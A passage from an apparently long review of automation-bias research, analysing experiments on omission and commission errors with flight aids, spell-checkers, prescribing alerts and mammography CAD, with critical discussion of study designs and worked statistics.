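One difference between the two experiments is how long people had to notice a problem. Students with the aid took 28 seconds on average to notice the early conflict, which the aid had missed, compared with 14 seconds for students without it. For the conflict near the end, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, which is no real difference. A conflict stayed on the radar for 90 seconds, so a delay of 14 seconds did no harm. A gauge in Skitka's experiment stayed in the red for only ten seconds, so the same delay would have turned a detection into a miss. An aid might therefore slow people down by a similar amount in both tasks but cause omission errors only in Skitka's.

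The radar task also gave students a reason to keep looking at the screen. The aid never announced the Xs, which appeared where the altitudes normally did, so students searching for Xs also looked at the numbers that would reveal a conflict. Both groups found the Xs about equally fast, and neither slowed down over the two hours, which suggests that the aid didn't stop anyone from scanning the screen. Skitka's aid, by contrast, monitored all the gauges and waypoints. Students could rely on it instead of looking at that half of the screen, and the joystick gave them a constant reason to look elsewhere.

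Workload is another difference, because the radar students had one screen to watch and no aircraft to fly.

All 20 students with the radar aid caught the early conflict that it had missed. After that, they knew from experience, not just from the instructions, that the aid could fail, which may be why they were no longer slower near the end. A student who overlooks an aid's first failure doesn't learn this and may keep overlooking later ones. That would also help explain why the students with Skitka's aid varied so much.

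A newer experiment suggests that air traffic control tasks may be vulnerable to errors with automated aids. In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), participants looked for conflicts with a decision aid or by hand. With the aid, they were more accurate than by hand when it was correct, but made more errors when it was incorrect. This result does not isolate omission errors, because an aid can be incorrect in ways other than failing to flag a conflict. Loft mainly studied how people use such an aid, with a computational model to measure how far participants weighed its advice against what they saw and how far they let it trigger their response more or less by itself.

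### Steady aids and erratic ones

If noticing an aid's failures keeps people alert, they should make fewer omission errors when its performance varies than when it is constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Their 40 participants flew a desktop simulation for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine caught a percentage of the malfunctions and left the rest to the participant. This percentage stayed constant at a low or high level for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

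After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures of an automated routine if its reliability was constant than if it alternated. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and colleagues presented these results as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

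The single-task result would explain why the aid did so little harm to the radar students' performance, since they also had only monitoring to do. It fits the view that omission errors come from competition for attention. It fits less well with Young and Stanton's theory that attention shrinks when there is too little work, which predicts that people with only one task should have done worse. Perhaps half an hour of watching dials is enough work to keep attention from shrinking, but then the theory needs to specify the workload below which attention shrinks.

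The experiment's implications for reasonable reliance are less clear. If people weighed the effort of checking against the risk of missing a failure, they would check a poor aid often and a good one seldom, and steady performance wouldn't matter in itself. Participants with a constantly poor routine therefore had good reason to keep checking. But Parasuraman and colleagues found worse detection with constant routines, a group that included poor ones, than with alternating routines. This looks more like people ceasing to notice something that never changes than like people weighing effort against risk.

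A defender of reasonable reliance could reply that participants with the alternating routine kept checking because they could not be sure whether they were in a good or a bad ten minutes. Someone with a constant routine can settle on one rate of checking, which may reasonably be low if the fuel also needs attention. An experimenter could decide between the two readings by telling participants each time the routine's reliability changed. People who check because they are uncertain should then check less during the good periods, while people whose attention simply responds to change should stay alert throughout.

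The main comparison here shows that the pattern of an aid's failures affects how many of them people catch. Because it compares two kinds of automation, it doesn't measure how many more malfunctions people miss with an aid than the same people would miss by hand.

### Professional pilots

Students in a laboratory might be worse monitors than pilots because they have had only a few minutes' practice or because nobody is harmed if they miss a gauge. In the 1998 study that defined automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and Heers therefore tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights that contained opportunities for both omission and commission errors.

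Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues found the link with felt accountability in an analysis they made after seeing the results, and it compares pilots with one another, not pilots with and without an aid. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

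Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Aviation Today describes something similar in the group's simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other indications of an engine fire besides the message on the alerting system. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

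Shutting down the engine was a commission error, but the episode matters for omission errors because much of the theory depends on what operators say they saw. If pilots can misremember evidence that fits the aid's message, they can presumably also misremember having checked a gauge and found it normal. An operator's detailed description of the evidence afterwards does not show that the only problem was a raised threshold for acting on it. An operator who insists that the altimeter read correctly may be reporting what they expected to see. Researchers who want to know what a pilot looked at need a recording made at the time.

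Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following developments closely may suspect that he has fallen behind before he suspects a fault in the equipment. This is a more sympathetic explanation than blind faith in the machine. The same self-doubt could cause an omission error, because someone who notices a strange reading but hears no alarm might well assume that he has misread it.

### Aids that almost never fail

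Skitka's aid missed an event about every eleven minutes, and the one on the simulated radar missed two in two hours. Airlines would not accept a warning system that failed so often. Experimenters use such unreliable aids because reliable ones take much longer to study. The 40 students with Skitka's aid each faced six events that it missed, or 240 in total, over about 44 hours of simulated flight combined. If the aid had missed one event in 1,000, with events still arriving every 40 seconds, it would have missed one about every eleven hours, and collecting 240 such events would have taken about 2,700 hours.

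In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated systems. They examined the system's reliability, the complexity of the monitoring, and the operator's trust in the system and experience with it. Experience is the hardest of these to reproduce in a short experiment, because an airline pilot may have worked for years with an alarm that has never failed to sound.

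Research on AI in the workplace often focuses on problems other than omission errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies and defined automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This definition fits the pilots who shut down an engine better than it fits the students who never looked at the gauge.

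The 41% figure could be too high or too low for a real cockpit. It may be too low because, by the pharmacist's arithmetic, people have less reason to look for an aid's failures when those failures are rarer. The first failure on the radar screen, which doubled the time that students took to respond, is further evidence that it is too low. But it may be too high because pilots have far more training than the students, usually have a colleague beside them, and may have much longer than ten seconds before a drifting altitude becomes dangerous. The students' results do show that the aid caused the difference between the groups, because both faced identical events and only one had the aid.

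The number of omission errors in service is the number of problems the aid misses multiplied by the share of those that the crew also misses. That share depends on how often the aid has failed the crew before, so a share measured in a laboratory with an aid that fails every eleven minutes can't simply be applied to one that fails once in a career.

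## Experiments with spell-checkers and prescribing alerts

The flight students who missed so much when their aid gave no alert were doing several tasks at once, whereas the radar students, who had only one task, missed hardly more than people without an aid. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) write in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that the prevailing view in human factors research was that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once.

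Checking a document is a good test of that view. Someone reading through a letter has only one task, the mistakes stay on the page instead of disappearing after ten seconds, and the reader has what they need to find them. If people still miss more mistakes with an imperfect checker on than with it off, competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation.

### Strong writers and a silent spell-checker

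Galletta and colleagues (2005) asked 65 students at an American university to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The letter contained five mistakes that the software underlined, five that it didn't (including "role-out"), and five correct passages that it underlined. The software was on for 37 students and off for 28, so the researchers could compare how often students missed the same mistakes with and without it. They also used university admissions test scores to divide the students at the median into stronger and weaker writers.

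The software worked as intended on the mistakes it underlined. When it was off, weaker writers left many more of these mistakes than stronger writers, but when it was on, the two groups left about the same number. Both groups also accepted false alerts. For example, Word underlined "regression" in "Multiple regression was run" and suggested "regressions". It then suggested changing "was" to "were", so a writer who accepted both changes produced a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.

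With the software off, stronger writers were much better than weaker ones at finding the mistakes that Word doesn't underline. Surprisingly, with it on, the stronger writers left about twice as many of these mistakes and did no better than the weaker writers.

The stronger writers' higher excess miss rate may reflect how many mistakes they could find unaided rather than greater reliance on the software. An excess miss rate cannot be higher than the share of problems that people find unaided. A weak writer who finds one of the five mistakes without the software can miss at most that one because of it, an excess of 20 percentage points. A strong writer who finds four can have an excess of up to 80 points. Two writers who rely on the software equally can therefore have very different excess miss rates.

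### Laziness or hesitation

Galletta and colleagues thought that the stronger writers trusted the software too much and behaved as if they were lazy, leaving the tedious search for mistakes to a program that seemed to be doing it already.

Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, prefer an explanation that Strigini and Ayton had earlier proposed with Alberdi. A strong writer hesitates at "role-out" because it looks odd, then sees no underline and decides that it must be right. A weak writer doesn't hesitate over it and would have left it in with or without the software. On this account, the stronger writers did search the letter themselves but relied on the software when they were unsure. Research on mammograms has found a similar pattern among the more able readers.

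If writers are lazy, they should miss some easy mistakes as well as difficult ones, and should read the letter faster when the software is on. If they are hesitant, they should miss only the mistakes they find difficult, and an eye tracker should show them lingering on the words they leave unchanged. Galletta and colleagues counted the mistakes left in the letter, and that count could fit either explanation.

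A writer who defers to a spell-checker out of hesitation rather than laziness is still reasoning poorly about "role-out". A spell-checker that only looks words up in a dictionary will not flag "role" whether or not the writer has used it correctly, so the lack of a flag is no evidence that the word is right. Letting an aid decide a close call can be good reasoning when the aid has checked for the error in question, as with the radiologist who lowers her estimate when the program marks nothing.

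### One checker with two settings

In their own experiment, Gadala and colleagues studied the alerting threshold, a setting on many aids that determines how suspicious something must look before the aid gives an alert. A low threshold makes the aid more sensitive but also produces more false alerts.

Forty-seven people each edited two easy and two difficult passages of about 650 words, with six minutes for an easy passage and nine for a difficult one. A simulated spell-checker highlighted suspicious words in red without suggesting corrections. Everyone used it at both settings. The sensitive setting highlighted every misspelling. The other, "specific" setting gave fewer false alerts but missed some misspellings, mostly homophones such as "their" for "there". The researchers kept the total number of errors by the checker the same:

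| Per passage | Misspellings | Missed by the checker | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sensitive setting | 13 | 0 | 9 |
| Easy, specific setting | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Difficult, sensitive setting | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| Difficult, specific setting | 17 | 7 | 5 |

On average, the setting made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the specific one, and about 12 in a difficult passage with either. These figures include correct words that people had changed to wrong ones. But on the easy passages, the better editors made 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors made fewer with the specific one. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors made fewer errors with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

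The evidence that the best setting depends on ability is weaker than the 30% suggests. Gadala and colleagues tested for it in eight ways, using two measures of ability, two scoring rules and two levels of difficulty, and only one test gave a statistically significant result (*p* = 0.040). Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. These tests overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The significant test also measured ability by the total number of errors in the same four passages, so the measures of ability and the result were partly the same. When ability was measured by a separate dictation test, the effect was not significant. The evidence is better for the more complicated claim that the best setting depends on ability and difficulty together, which was significant in three of four tests.

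The better editors did worse at the setting where the checker missed misspellings. This could mean that able people are harmed most when an aid misses errors. But the sensitive setting may have helped them simply because it flagged six more misspellings in each easy passage, which good editors knew how to correct. The experiment had no group without a checker, so it cannot separate the harm done by the checker's failure to flag errors from the loss of a useful alert.

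Many of the misses weren't omission errors, because the checker had highlighted the words. Across the four passages, each person faced 60 misspellings, and the checker highlighted 47 of them. The people who did worse in the dictation left an average of 36 uncorrected. At most 13 of those could have been unhighlighted, so on average they failed to correct at least 23 that the checker had highlighted. Some may have run out of time, and others presumably saw the red highlight but didn't know the right spelling.

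The design does show that a general impression of an aid can mislead. In an easy passage at the specific setting, the checker left 11 of the 14 manipulated homophones unflagged, and five of those 11 were wrong. Since half of the 14 were wrong to begin with, the lack of a flag lowered the chance of a mistake only from 50% to 45%. The checker also left 17 of the other manipulated words unflagged, and only one of those was wrong. An editor who trusted unflagged words of both kinds equally would be right about nearly all the ordinary words but wrong about almost half the homophones.

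People also couldn't tell which setting suited them. Of the 35 who had a preference, the number who preferred the setting with which they had made fewer errors was no higher than chance could explain. Better spellers were no better at choosing.

### Nine patients and a drug reference

Lyell and colleagues studied the same question in prescribing. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient had a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of these nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Students had no time limit and could look up any medicine in a standard Australian drug reference with a click or two.

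Every student prescribed for three patients without an aid, three with an aid that flagged the dangerous medicine, and three with an aid that was silent about it and flagged a safe medicine instead. The researchers randomised which patients went with which condition, so the aid didn't miss harder mistakes than it flagged. That removes the easiest way to spoil the unaided comparison. Students missed the following shares of dangerous medicines:

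| Type of case | No aid | Aid flagged the mistake | Aid silent about the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |

The excess miss rate is 77.8 − 49.1 = 28.7 percentage points. Lyell and colleagues mean percentage points when they write that students missed "28.7% more" mistakes, although a reader could easily take this to mean a rise from 49.1% to about 63%. As a proportion, students missed about 58% more. The researchers also write that incorrect alerts increased prescribing errors by 86.6%, and that figure is a proportion. It covers every kind of error, including safe medicines that students left out because of a false alert. It somewhat overstates the increase because it compares raw totals, even though the researchers counted omission errors in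 356 cases with the incorrect aid and only 324 without an aid.

The medical students found 51% of the mistakes without an aid, but only 22% when they had an aid that did not flag them. This drop of 29 percentage points is smaller than the 38-point drop in Skitka's experiment, where the students went from 97% to 59%. But the medical students' detection rate fell by more than half, while the rate for Skitka's students fell by about two-fifths.

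The 28.7 points do not measure the effect of silence alone, because whenever the aid missed the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alert about a safe one. A false alert might make students more suspicious of the aid and so reduce their misses. It might also use up their attention or make them feel they had found the problem. The design encouraged that second reaction, since every aided case was set up to produce exactly one alert, and a student who had dealt with it could feel that the case was finished. Isolating the effect of silence would have required cases in which the aid missed the dangerous medicine and gave no alert at all.

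The instructions may also have widened the gap. When students had no aid, the researchers told them so and advised them to use the drug reference to find mistakes. For the aid, the researchers gave a general warning beforehand that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always double-check. A reminder given when it is needed probably has more effect than a general warning, though both gave the same advice.

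The researchers described the aid as "highly accurate", but it was wrong in three of its six cases and missed half of the dangerous medicines. About one in five of all the medicines on the lists was dangerous, as was about one in seven of those the aid didn't flag, so the lack of a flag should have reassured students only slightly. They didn't know this, and they got no feedback during the experiment that could have shown them. Students who believed the researchers' description had a reason to rely on the aid, although they also had clear instructions not to.

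### What students looked up

The hospital system logged every visit to the drug reference. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs to see whether students had looked up the dangerous medicine. They left out the interrupted cases, because the interruption came while students were reading drug information. This left 240 cases in each condition.

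Without an aid, students looked up the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of cases. They looked it up about as often (44.2%) when the aid correctly flagged it, but only 15.4% of the time when the aid missed it and wrongly flagged a safe one instead. In those cases, they looked up the safe medicine 48.9% of the time, about three times as often as the dangerous one.

The percentages given in the paper translate into these numbers of cases:

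| | No aid | Aid silent |
|---|---|---|
| Looked it up and found the mistake | 73 | 20 |
| Looked it up but missed the mistake | 40 | 17 |
| Found the mistake without looking it up | 54 | 35 |
| Missed the mistake without looking it up | 73 | 168 |

With the silent aid, students found 72 fewer mistakes (55 instead of 127). Of these, 53 were mistakes that students had found after consulting the reference, so most of the drop was associated with less searching.

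Less use of the reference doesn't account for the other 19. Students who found a mistake without looking it up must have recognised it from their own knowledge or guessed. The lack of an alert can't have removed that knowledge. Yet there were fewer of these finds when the aid gave no alert, even though far more students left the reference closed. Perhaps students gave less thought to medicines that the aid hadn't flagged. Or perhaps they had the same doubts as before but wanted a stronger reason to reject a medicine, which would be a raised threshold.

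Students who looked up the dangerous medicine still missed the danger 45.9% of the time with a silent aid and 35.4% of the time with no aid. This "looking but not seeing" was common even without an aid, evidently because it is hard to connect a page about a drug with one line of a patient's history. Only the difference of about ten points could be due to the aid, and it could easily be chance, since students looked up the medicine in just 37 cases with the silent aid.

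Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that looking up fewer medicines caused the extra misses. The logs alone can't establish this, because students may be more likely to look up a medicine they already suspect. For example, a student who vaguely remembers that a drug is bad for the kidneys will check its page and find the warning. Suspicion would then explain some of the link between looking up medicines and finding problems, because it leads to both.

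A student with a faint suspicion about a medicine might look it up when there is no aid, but take the absence of an alert to mean the medicine is fine when there is one. The log would record that student the same way as one who had stopped thinking about unflagged medicines altogether. The researchers could have told them apart by asking students to rate how worried they were about each medicine before they submitted the prescription, although the question itself might well have prompted them to check.

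Students who made omission errors also reported a lower mental load than those who didn't, according to another analysis of the experiment that the 2019 paper describes. That counts against the idea that they missed mistakes because they were overloaded. What did cause the misses is less clear, since people who don't look things up have less to keep in mind, and the low load could be a result of not checking.

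Eleven of the 120 students never opened the reference for any of the six patients in this analysis, while 34 opened it at least once for every patient. As in Skitka's experiment, the average excess probably describes individual students poorly.

### How good a prescribing aid has to be

With the three miss rates from the 2017 paper, one can work out how sensitive an aid must be to reduce misses overall. Suppose that it flags a share *s* of all dangerous prescriptions. Students miss 8.3% of the ones it flags and 77.8% of the rest, so their overall miss rate is

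8.3% × *s* + 77.8% × (1 − *s*)

Without an aid they miss 49.1%. The aid breaks even when the two are equal, which happens at

*s* = (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3) = 28.7 / 69.5, or about 41%

Excluding the interrupted cases, as the 2019 analysis does, raises this only to about 44%. An aid that flags more than about two-fifths of dangerous prescriptions therefore reduces misses, despite the omission errors it causes.

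Skitka's figures gave a much higher minimum sensitivity, about 75%, mainly because her students were good at the task without help. The medical students missed nearly half of the mistakes unaided, so each alert helped them much more. An aid for experienced pharmacists would probably need a higher sensitivity than one for students, because pharmacists miss fewer mistakes on their own.

The formula gives these results for aids of different quality:

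| Sensitivity of the aid | Overall miss rate | Share of the misses that the aid didn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 49% | – |
| 30% | 57% | 96% |
| 50% | 43% | 90% |
| 70% | 29% | 80% |
| 90% | 15% | 51% |
| 99% | 9% | 9% |

Of 100 dangerous prescriptions, the aid with 90% sensitivity flags 90. Students let through about seven and a half of those, and nearly eight of the ten it does not flag. Without any aid, they would have missed about five of those ten, so the lack of an alert causes about three misses. The alerts prevent about 37. A hospital that investigated its 15 remaining misses would find that the aid had given no alert in half of them, and might conclude that the aid was dangerous even though it had cut the total by more than two-thirds.

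The 30% row is plausible for other kinds of aid. Galletta and colleagues cite a test in which Word 2003 detected six of the 20 most common grammatical errors. People editing letters may not miss errors at the same rates as medical students, but an aid that detects so few errors could plausibly leave its users worse off.

The table uses the same miss rates for every level of sensitivity, but the real rates almost certainly vary with it. By the pharmacist's arithmetic, the 77.8% miss rate should rise as an aid becomes more sensitive. But even if students found none of the unflagged mistakes, an aid with 90% sensitivity would bring the overall miss rate down to about 17%. The break-even point would rise to 56% sensitivity, so any aid above that would reduce misses however heavily students relied on it, as long as they heeded its alerts.

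The weaker assumption is that people heed alerts. Clinicians frequently override them in practice, and the extra false alerts from a more sensitive aid could make them do so more often. The students overrode some correct alerts, often explaining that the patient needed the medicine or took it regularly. If the miss rate on flagged mistakes rose from 8.3% to 46%, the aid with 90% sensitivity would no longer have any benefit, even if students missed no more of the unflagged mistakes than before. At that sensitivity, ignored alerts could account for many more misses than omission errors, because the aid flags nine times as many mistakes as it leaves unflagged.

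A real aid might also miss different kinds of mistakes from those it flags. If it misses mainly obscure ones, its failure to flag them would cause fewer extra misses, because people would have overlooked most of them anyway. A software fault that left obvious mistakes unflagged could cause many more.

False alerts also cause harm. Students withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of cases when the aid wrongly flagged it, compared with 7.4% without an aid. Going without a necessary drug may harm a patient as much as taking a dangerous one. An aid that passes the break-even point for misses could still not be worth using if it gives enough false alerts.

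### Whether it takes several tasks

The prescribing experiment seems to refute the claim that an aid causes omission errors only when people do several tasks at once. Students dealt with one patient at a time, took as long as they liked and had nothing else to attend to. Even in the uninterrupted simple cases, with three medicines to check, an aid that gave no alert raised the miss rate by 33 percentage points. Galletta's writers also had a single task, editing a letter.

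A narrower version of Parasuraman and Manzey's claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* still holds, because they tied only complacency, not automation bias, to competing tasks. But if a theory counts an omission error as automation bias whenever there is one task and as complacency whenever there are several, no omission error could show that it is wrong about either.

Someone who thinks attention is the cause could reply that prescribing is several tasks in one. A student has to compare each medicine with every other medicine and with every other fact in the patient's history. A simple case, with three medicines and three other facts, requires 12 comparisons, and a complex case, with eight medicines and nine other facts, requires 100. If comparisons compete for attention as separate tasks do, an aid that fails to flag an error should do more harm in the complex cases.

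When the aid was silent, students' miss rate was 4.2 percentage points lower in complex cases than in simple ones, a difference well within chance. Interruptions, in which students had to stop and calculate a dose from three pieces of information, also made almost no difference. With the aid silent, students missed 79.3% of mistakes when interrupted and 79.2% when not.

These null results are weaker than they look. Lyell and colleagues planned the experiment to detect differences of 25 points or more, so they could have missed an effect of five or ten points. Students found the complex cases more demanding, but without an aid they missed nearly half of the mistakes in both simple and complex cases, which suggests that the extra information didn't make the dangerous medicine much harder to find. The interruptions were brief, and the half-finished prescription was still on the screen when students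 returned, so the result might be different on a busy ward. The rates with interruptions also cover only the students who triggered one, 84 of 120 without an aid and 116 with the silent aid, so the groups being compared weren't quite the same.

The effort of checking may matter more than the number of tasks. Lyell and colleagues suggest that automation bias may depend on how complex it is to verify that the aid is working properly, and that doing several tasks at once adds to this complexity. The people in Parasuraman's experiment who did well with only one task could check the automated routine by glancing at a dial. The radar students could check theirs by reading the altitudes they were already scanning. A medical student has to open a page, read it and apply it to the patient for every medicine on the list. The pharmacist's rule implies that a search is worth making less often when it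 takes more effort. An extra task makes checking harder because even a glance takes the operator's eyes off something else.

This would explain why a second task seems essential in some experiments and unnecessary in others, but the explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. The complex cases don't clearly support it, since they required more checking but showed no larger excess. A direct test would vary the effort of checking and the number of tasks separately. Half of the students could get a one-line list of dangers beside each medicine while the other half had to open the full reference, and half of each group could also be required to answer a pager. If the effort of checking causes the excess, the one-line list should remove most of it for students without a pager, and adding the pager should bring some of it back.

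## Reading medical images with computer marks

The medical students had to open a drug reference to find what the aid had missed. Someone reading a medical image already has the evidence in view but may still overlook it. In breast screening, a reader (often a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer) examines four X-rays, two of each breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The sign of cancer may be a faint mass or a few specks of calcium in dense tissue, and most women screened have no cancer.

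The aid is a program that searches the images the reader examines and marks suspicious areas. A reader can miss a cancer by overlooking it, or by seeing it and judging it harmless. The designers of early programs meant the marks to prevent only the first mistake. One such program, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in an early evaluation, but it placed about two marks on each woman's images. In ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, nearly all of those marks are false.

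### When the reader sees the marks

In second-look use, the reader examines the images alone, then sees the marks and looks again. The absence of a mark therefore can't cut the first search short, although a reader who knows that a second look is coming may search less carefully. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared radiologists' reports before and after they saw an AI's output, and counted the lesions they added. The most common additions were calcifications, at about 24 per 1,000 breasts. This count can show what radiologists gained from the AI, but not which lesions they missed because they expected the AI to find them.

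Other systems show the marks from the start. This saves time, but a radiologist may go straight to the marked areas and only glance at the rest.

Some software instead sorts whole images and labels some of them normal. If nobody opens those images, a cancer in one of them is an aid miss but not an omission error, because no operator had the evidence. If a reader opens them, the label may encourage a quick look. Karraz and Shahin give the example of a doctor who shortens the inspection of a skin lesion because it is labeled "benign".

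### Cancers that the program left unmarked

The most direct test in mammography of how readers respond when a program fails to mark a cancer began as a follow-up to a British trial of R2 ImageChecker. In the trial, 50 readers examined images from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Each reader saw every case twice, with and without the program, at least a week apart. The program had no significant effect on how many women the readers recalled, either with cancer or without. But the program had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how such misses affect readers.

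Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a new set of mammograms from 60 women, 30 of them with cancer. The program had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had left nine of those women's images unmarked and marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial examined the set with the program's marks, without being told that it would miss many more cancers than before.

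They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial. The researchers hadn't planned a control group, but they now needed to know whether these cancers were simply harder to see. They recruited 19 other readers to examine the same images without the program. The two groups missed these shares of the cancers:

| Cancers | With the program | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
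| 10 correctly marked | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 47% | 34% | 13 points |
| 9 with no marks at all | 79% | 54% | 25 points |

The first difference could easily be chance, but the other two were statistically significant.

Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were. From their comments, the researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays, including four of the nine the program had not marked. Readers missed the other five unmarked cancers 67% of the time with the program and 46% of the time without it, a difference of 21 points.

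Judging by the published percentages, though, readers without the program recalled the four women with "invisible" cancers about 36% of the time, while readers with it recalled them about 6% of the time. Readers without the program recalled only 12% of the healthy women whose images had no marks, so something in the four women's images must have looked suspicious, even if it wasn't the tumour. Leaving these women out makes the program's effect look smaller.

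A bigger problem is that the researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The group without the program also recalled more healthy women (14% against 10%, a difference that could be chance) and found more of the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have given the other group an advantage. If the nine-point gap on those cancers came entirely from differences between the groups, it should be subtracted from the 21 points, which leaves an excess of 12. That may be too much to subtract, because the program itself could have caused part of the gap.

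The readers' experience in the trial may also have increased the excess. In each set of 60 women in the trial, the program left no marks on the images of only one or two women with cancer and six to 11 healthy women. The chance that an unmarked woman had cancer was therefore between 8% and 25%, compared with about 33% for all the women. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked women (33%) had cancer, compared with 50% of the whole set. A reader who had learned from the trial how much to trust the absence of marks would therefore trust it too much when reading the new set.

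Some readers didn't notice the change. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of those thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

### How gains and losses cancel out

The original trial avoids the problem of unequal groups, because the same people read the same images with and without the program. In Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, the researchers looked at the decisions about women with cancer that differed between the two readings:

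| Cancers | Right only with the program | Right only without it | Net effect of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 correctly marked | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| 15 not correctly marked | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| All 60 | 220 | 202 | +18 |

The net gain is 18 correct decisions out of almost 3,000, or 0.6 percentage points. Many of these 422 reversals probably had nothing to do with the marks, because readers often change their minds about an image anyway. But the marks seem to have influenced some of them, because the reversals depended on whether the program was right (*p* = 0.027), and chance reversals should not.

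The effects were small in both directions. On the 15 cancers that the program failed to mark correctly, the miss rate rose from about 57% without the program to 59% with it. On the other 45, it fell from about 14% to 12%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. Even without the program, readers missed those 15 cancers about four times as often as the other 45.

The two-point excess is far smaller than the 21-point excess in the follow-up. Part of the reason may be that most of the 15 cancers had marks elsewhere on the images. Only three to six had no marks at all, and readers with the program did worst on cancers of that kind in the follow-up.

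Counting recalls also hides some of the effect, because a reader can recall a woman with cancer for the wrong reason. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) checked the paper forms on which readers had marked each thing they noticed. They left out the cancers that every reader had caught both times. About 13.5% of the recalls of the remaining women were for something other than the cancer.

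These women had 82 separate signs of cancer between them. With the program on, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to note the signs it had correctly marked and 4.7 points less likely to note the signs it missed. Both changes were statistically significant, but the average change, one point, was not. The 4.7-point drop is the best-controlled estimate in these studies of the harm done when a program fails to mark a sign, because it comes from the same readers looking at the same signs with and without the program.

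Readers could record a sign as probably harmless, so those who saw an unmarked sign but wanted stronger evidence could still have noted it. The drop in signs recorded at all therefore hints that readers searched less, though busy readers may not write down signs they have already dismissed.

The absence of marks also helped readers avoid needless recalls. In the trial, readers recalled healthy women with unmarked images six percentage points less often when they had the program. The follow-up showed a similar difference, 6% with the program against 12% without it. Suppose a screening service has 2,000 women with unmarked images, one of whom has cancer. At the follow-up's rates, using the program would spare about 120 healthy women a needless recall and add 0.21 to the expected number of missed cancers. That is one extra missed cancer for about 570 needless recalls avoided. As with the pharmacist,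 whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### Good readers and difficult cancers

The small average effect might also combine gains for some readers with losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial to find out. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the program, and a reader's ability by

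share of women with cancer recalled − share of healthy women recalled

also without the program. Someone who recalls everybody scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

The researchers used regression to estimate how much the program changed the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a woman with a cancer of a given difficulty. They plotted this effect for all combinations of ability and difficulty, then used the plot to divide readers and cancers into groups. The 44 less able readers recalled women with the 45 easier cancers 1.6 percentage points more often with the program (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six best readers recalled women with the 15 difficult cancers 14.5 points less often with it (3.4 to 25.7).

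The gain is about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,977, and the loss is about 13 fewer out of 89. The program therefore helped slightly across a large set of cases and did proportionally more harm in a small set. Similarly, the strong writers left more mistakes in a letter when the spell-checker was on.

However, the result for the six best readers is less certain than the confidence intervals make it look, because the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were. The six also qualified as the best partly by doing well in the reading without the program, and some of that may have been luck. In that reading, they recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, while the other readers recalled 29%. With the program, the six recalled about 26%. If their whole lead had been luck, their rate would be expected to fall to around 29% even if the program had no effect.

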